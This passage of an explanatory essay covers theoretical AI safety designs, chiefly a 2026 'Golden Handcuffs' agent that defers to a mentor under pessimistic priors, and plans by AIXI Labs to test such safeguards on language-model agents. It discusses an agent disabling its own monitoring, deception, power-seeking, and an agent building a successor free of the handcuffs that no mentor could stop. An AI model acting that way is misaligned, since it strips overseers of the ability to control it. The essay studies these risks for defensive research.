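Cohen's later designs rely less on confinement and more on caution. In 2020, he and Hutter described an agent that plans with pessimistic models of the world and sometimes asks a mentor to act. In 2022, they and Neel Nanda studied an imitator that does not act when it is too unsure what a person would do. A 2025 design seeks reward while staying close to demonstrated human behaviour.

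*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler version. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

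The safety proof uses hypotheses much like the dogmatic prior's threat of punishment. For any event E that has never happened, such as the agent disabling its own monitoring, an ordinary model of the world has a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Past experience fits both equally well, and the variant's program is only about K(E) + C bits longer, where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the threat is large enough that the agent never causes E before a mentor does.

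Christiano's hostile programs also behave normally until a chosen moment, and the ideal predictor can't rule them out beforehand either. Here, an agent is cautious because it can't rule out such hypotheses.

Unlike BoMAI's guarantee, this one covers the first dangerous action. The mentors don't have to recognise every possible catastrophe, as long as they always know something safe to do. But the guarantee depends on C, which Ebtekar and Cohen don't estimate. If K(E) and C were both 100 bits, L would have to be 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

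Such an agent might need help almost constantly. The expected number of steps at which the safety rule calls for a mentor is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the weight of the true environment. With γ = 0.95, w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and L = 2²⁰⁰, the bound is about 2 × 10⁶⁴ steps. The actual number could be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but a vanishing share of steps. With their settings and γ = 0.95, the random turns alone give roughly these figures:

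| Step | Chance of starting a mentor's turn | Length of the turn | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 23 steps | 72% |
| 1 million | 1% | 46 steps | 32% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 69 steps | 6% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 92 steps | 0.9% |

A human mentor would have to do a lot of work before the share became small, but a trusted AI system could also act as the mentor.

The agent can't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so the rule that prevents new disasters may also prevent a breakthrough that no mentor can achieve.

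### Which guarantees could transfer

Even with better constants, these theorems would still be about uncomputable agents. In a comment on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth writes that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best. He therefore hopes to transfer only guarantees that still work when quantities change by a constant factor. He doubts that giving a system exactly the right values is robust in this way. He has more confidence in a system that does little damage while it repeatedly asks people to clarify its goals.

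The handcuffs illustrate the difference. Suppose a trained network underestimates every risk of disaster by a factor of ten. With L = 999, it might not call a mentor until the true risk reached 2% instead of 0.2%. Designers who knew about the error could compensate by making L about ten times larger, but no similar adjustment would help an agent whose goal omitted something people value.

Constants in program length are harder to tolerate because they appear in an exponent. An extra 30 bits in C would multiply the required L by about a billion. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* deals with large constants in prediction by giving the reference machine background information, and the same approach might help here. A program that recognises a disabled off switch could be very long if written from scratch, but much shorter if it could use an existing language model. Someone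 would still have to work out C for that machine.

A guarantee must also concern parts of the system that designers can access. Wyeth compares approaches to AI safety by the kind of access they assume. Some require designers to find a representation of human values inside a network, which he considers unrealistic. The approach based on AIXI assumes a planner with explicit goals and a learned predictive model whose inner workings may remain opaque.

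Wyeth thinks this describes pretrained language models fairly well, since they give explicit probabilities but people understand little of what happens inside them. The description fits less well after reinforcement learning, which trains a policy without exposing any explicit planning. The handcuffs rely on the agent's estimate of its future reward, which such a policy may not provide.

As practical substitutes, he suggests training a system only on short-term feedback, which corresponds to BoMAI's episodes, or using several expert models to detect unfamiliar situations. The original proof does not cover either substitute. A detector that recognised 99% of unfamiliar situations could still miss the one that led to the first disaster.

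### Testing the safeguards on language models

AIXI Labs plans to adapt the most promising safeguards to agents built from language models and then try to break those safeguards. Its founders say they are studying variants of AIXI to make such agents safer, not proposing to train language models to be more like AIXI. They think success is plausible only if aligning AI turns out to be easy and superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive. They argue that even failed safeguards could reveal more sophisticated dangers.

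The experimental work is at an early stage. In a 2026 job advert, AIXI Labs describes a core team of three (Wyeth, Hutter and Ebtekar) and seeks someone to help build its empirical research "essentially from scratch". The new researcher would test whether language-model agents show the risks that the theory predicts, such as deception and power-seeking, and report where the safeguards fail.

Nobody seems to have published tests of these safeguards on language-model agents yet. Ebtekar and Cohen's paper contains only theorems, though it cites other work that has trained a form of pessimism into neural networks. They say experiments will have to show whether any value of L makes an agent both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks. Those experiments would also need to check whether the agent builds a successor without the handcuffs, which the theorems don't rule out. A mentor who then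 took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.
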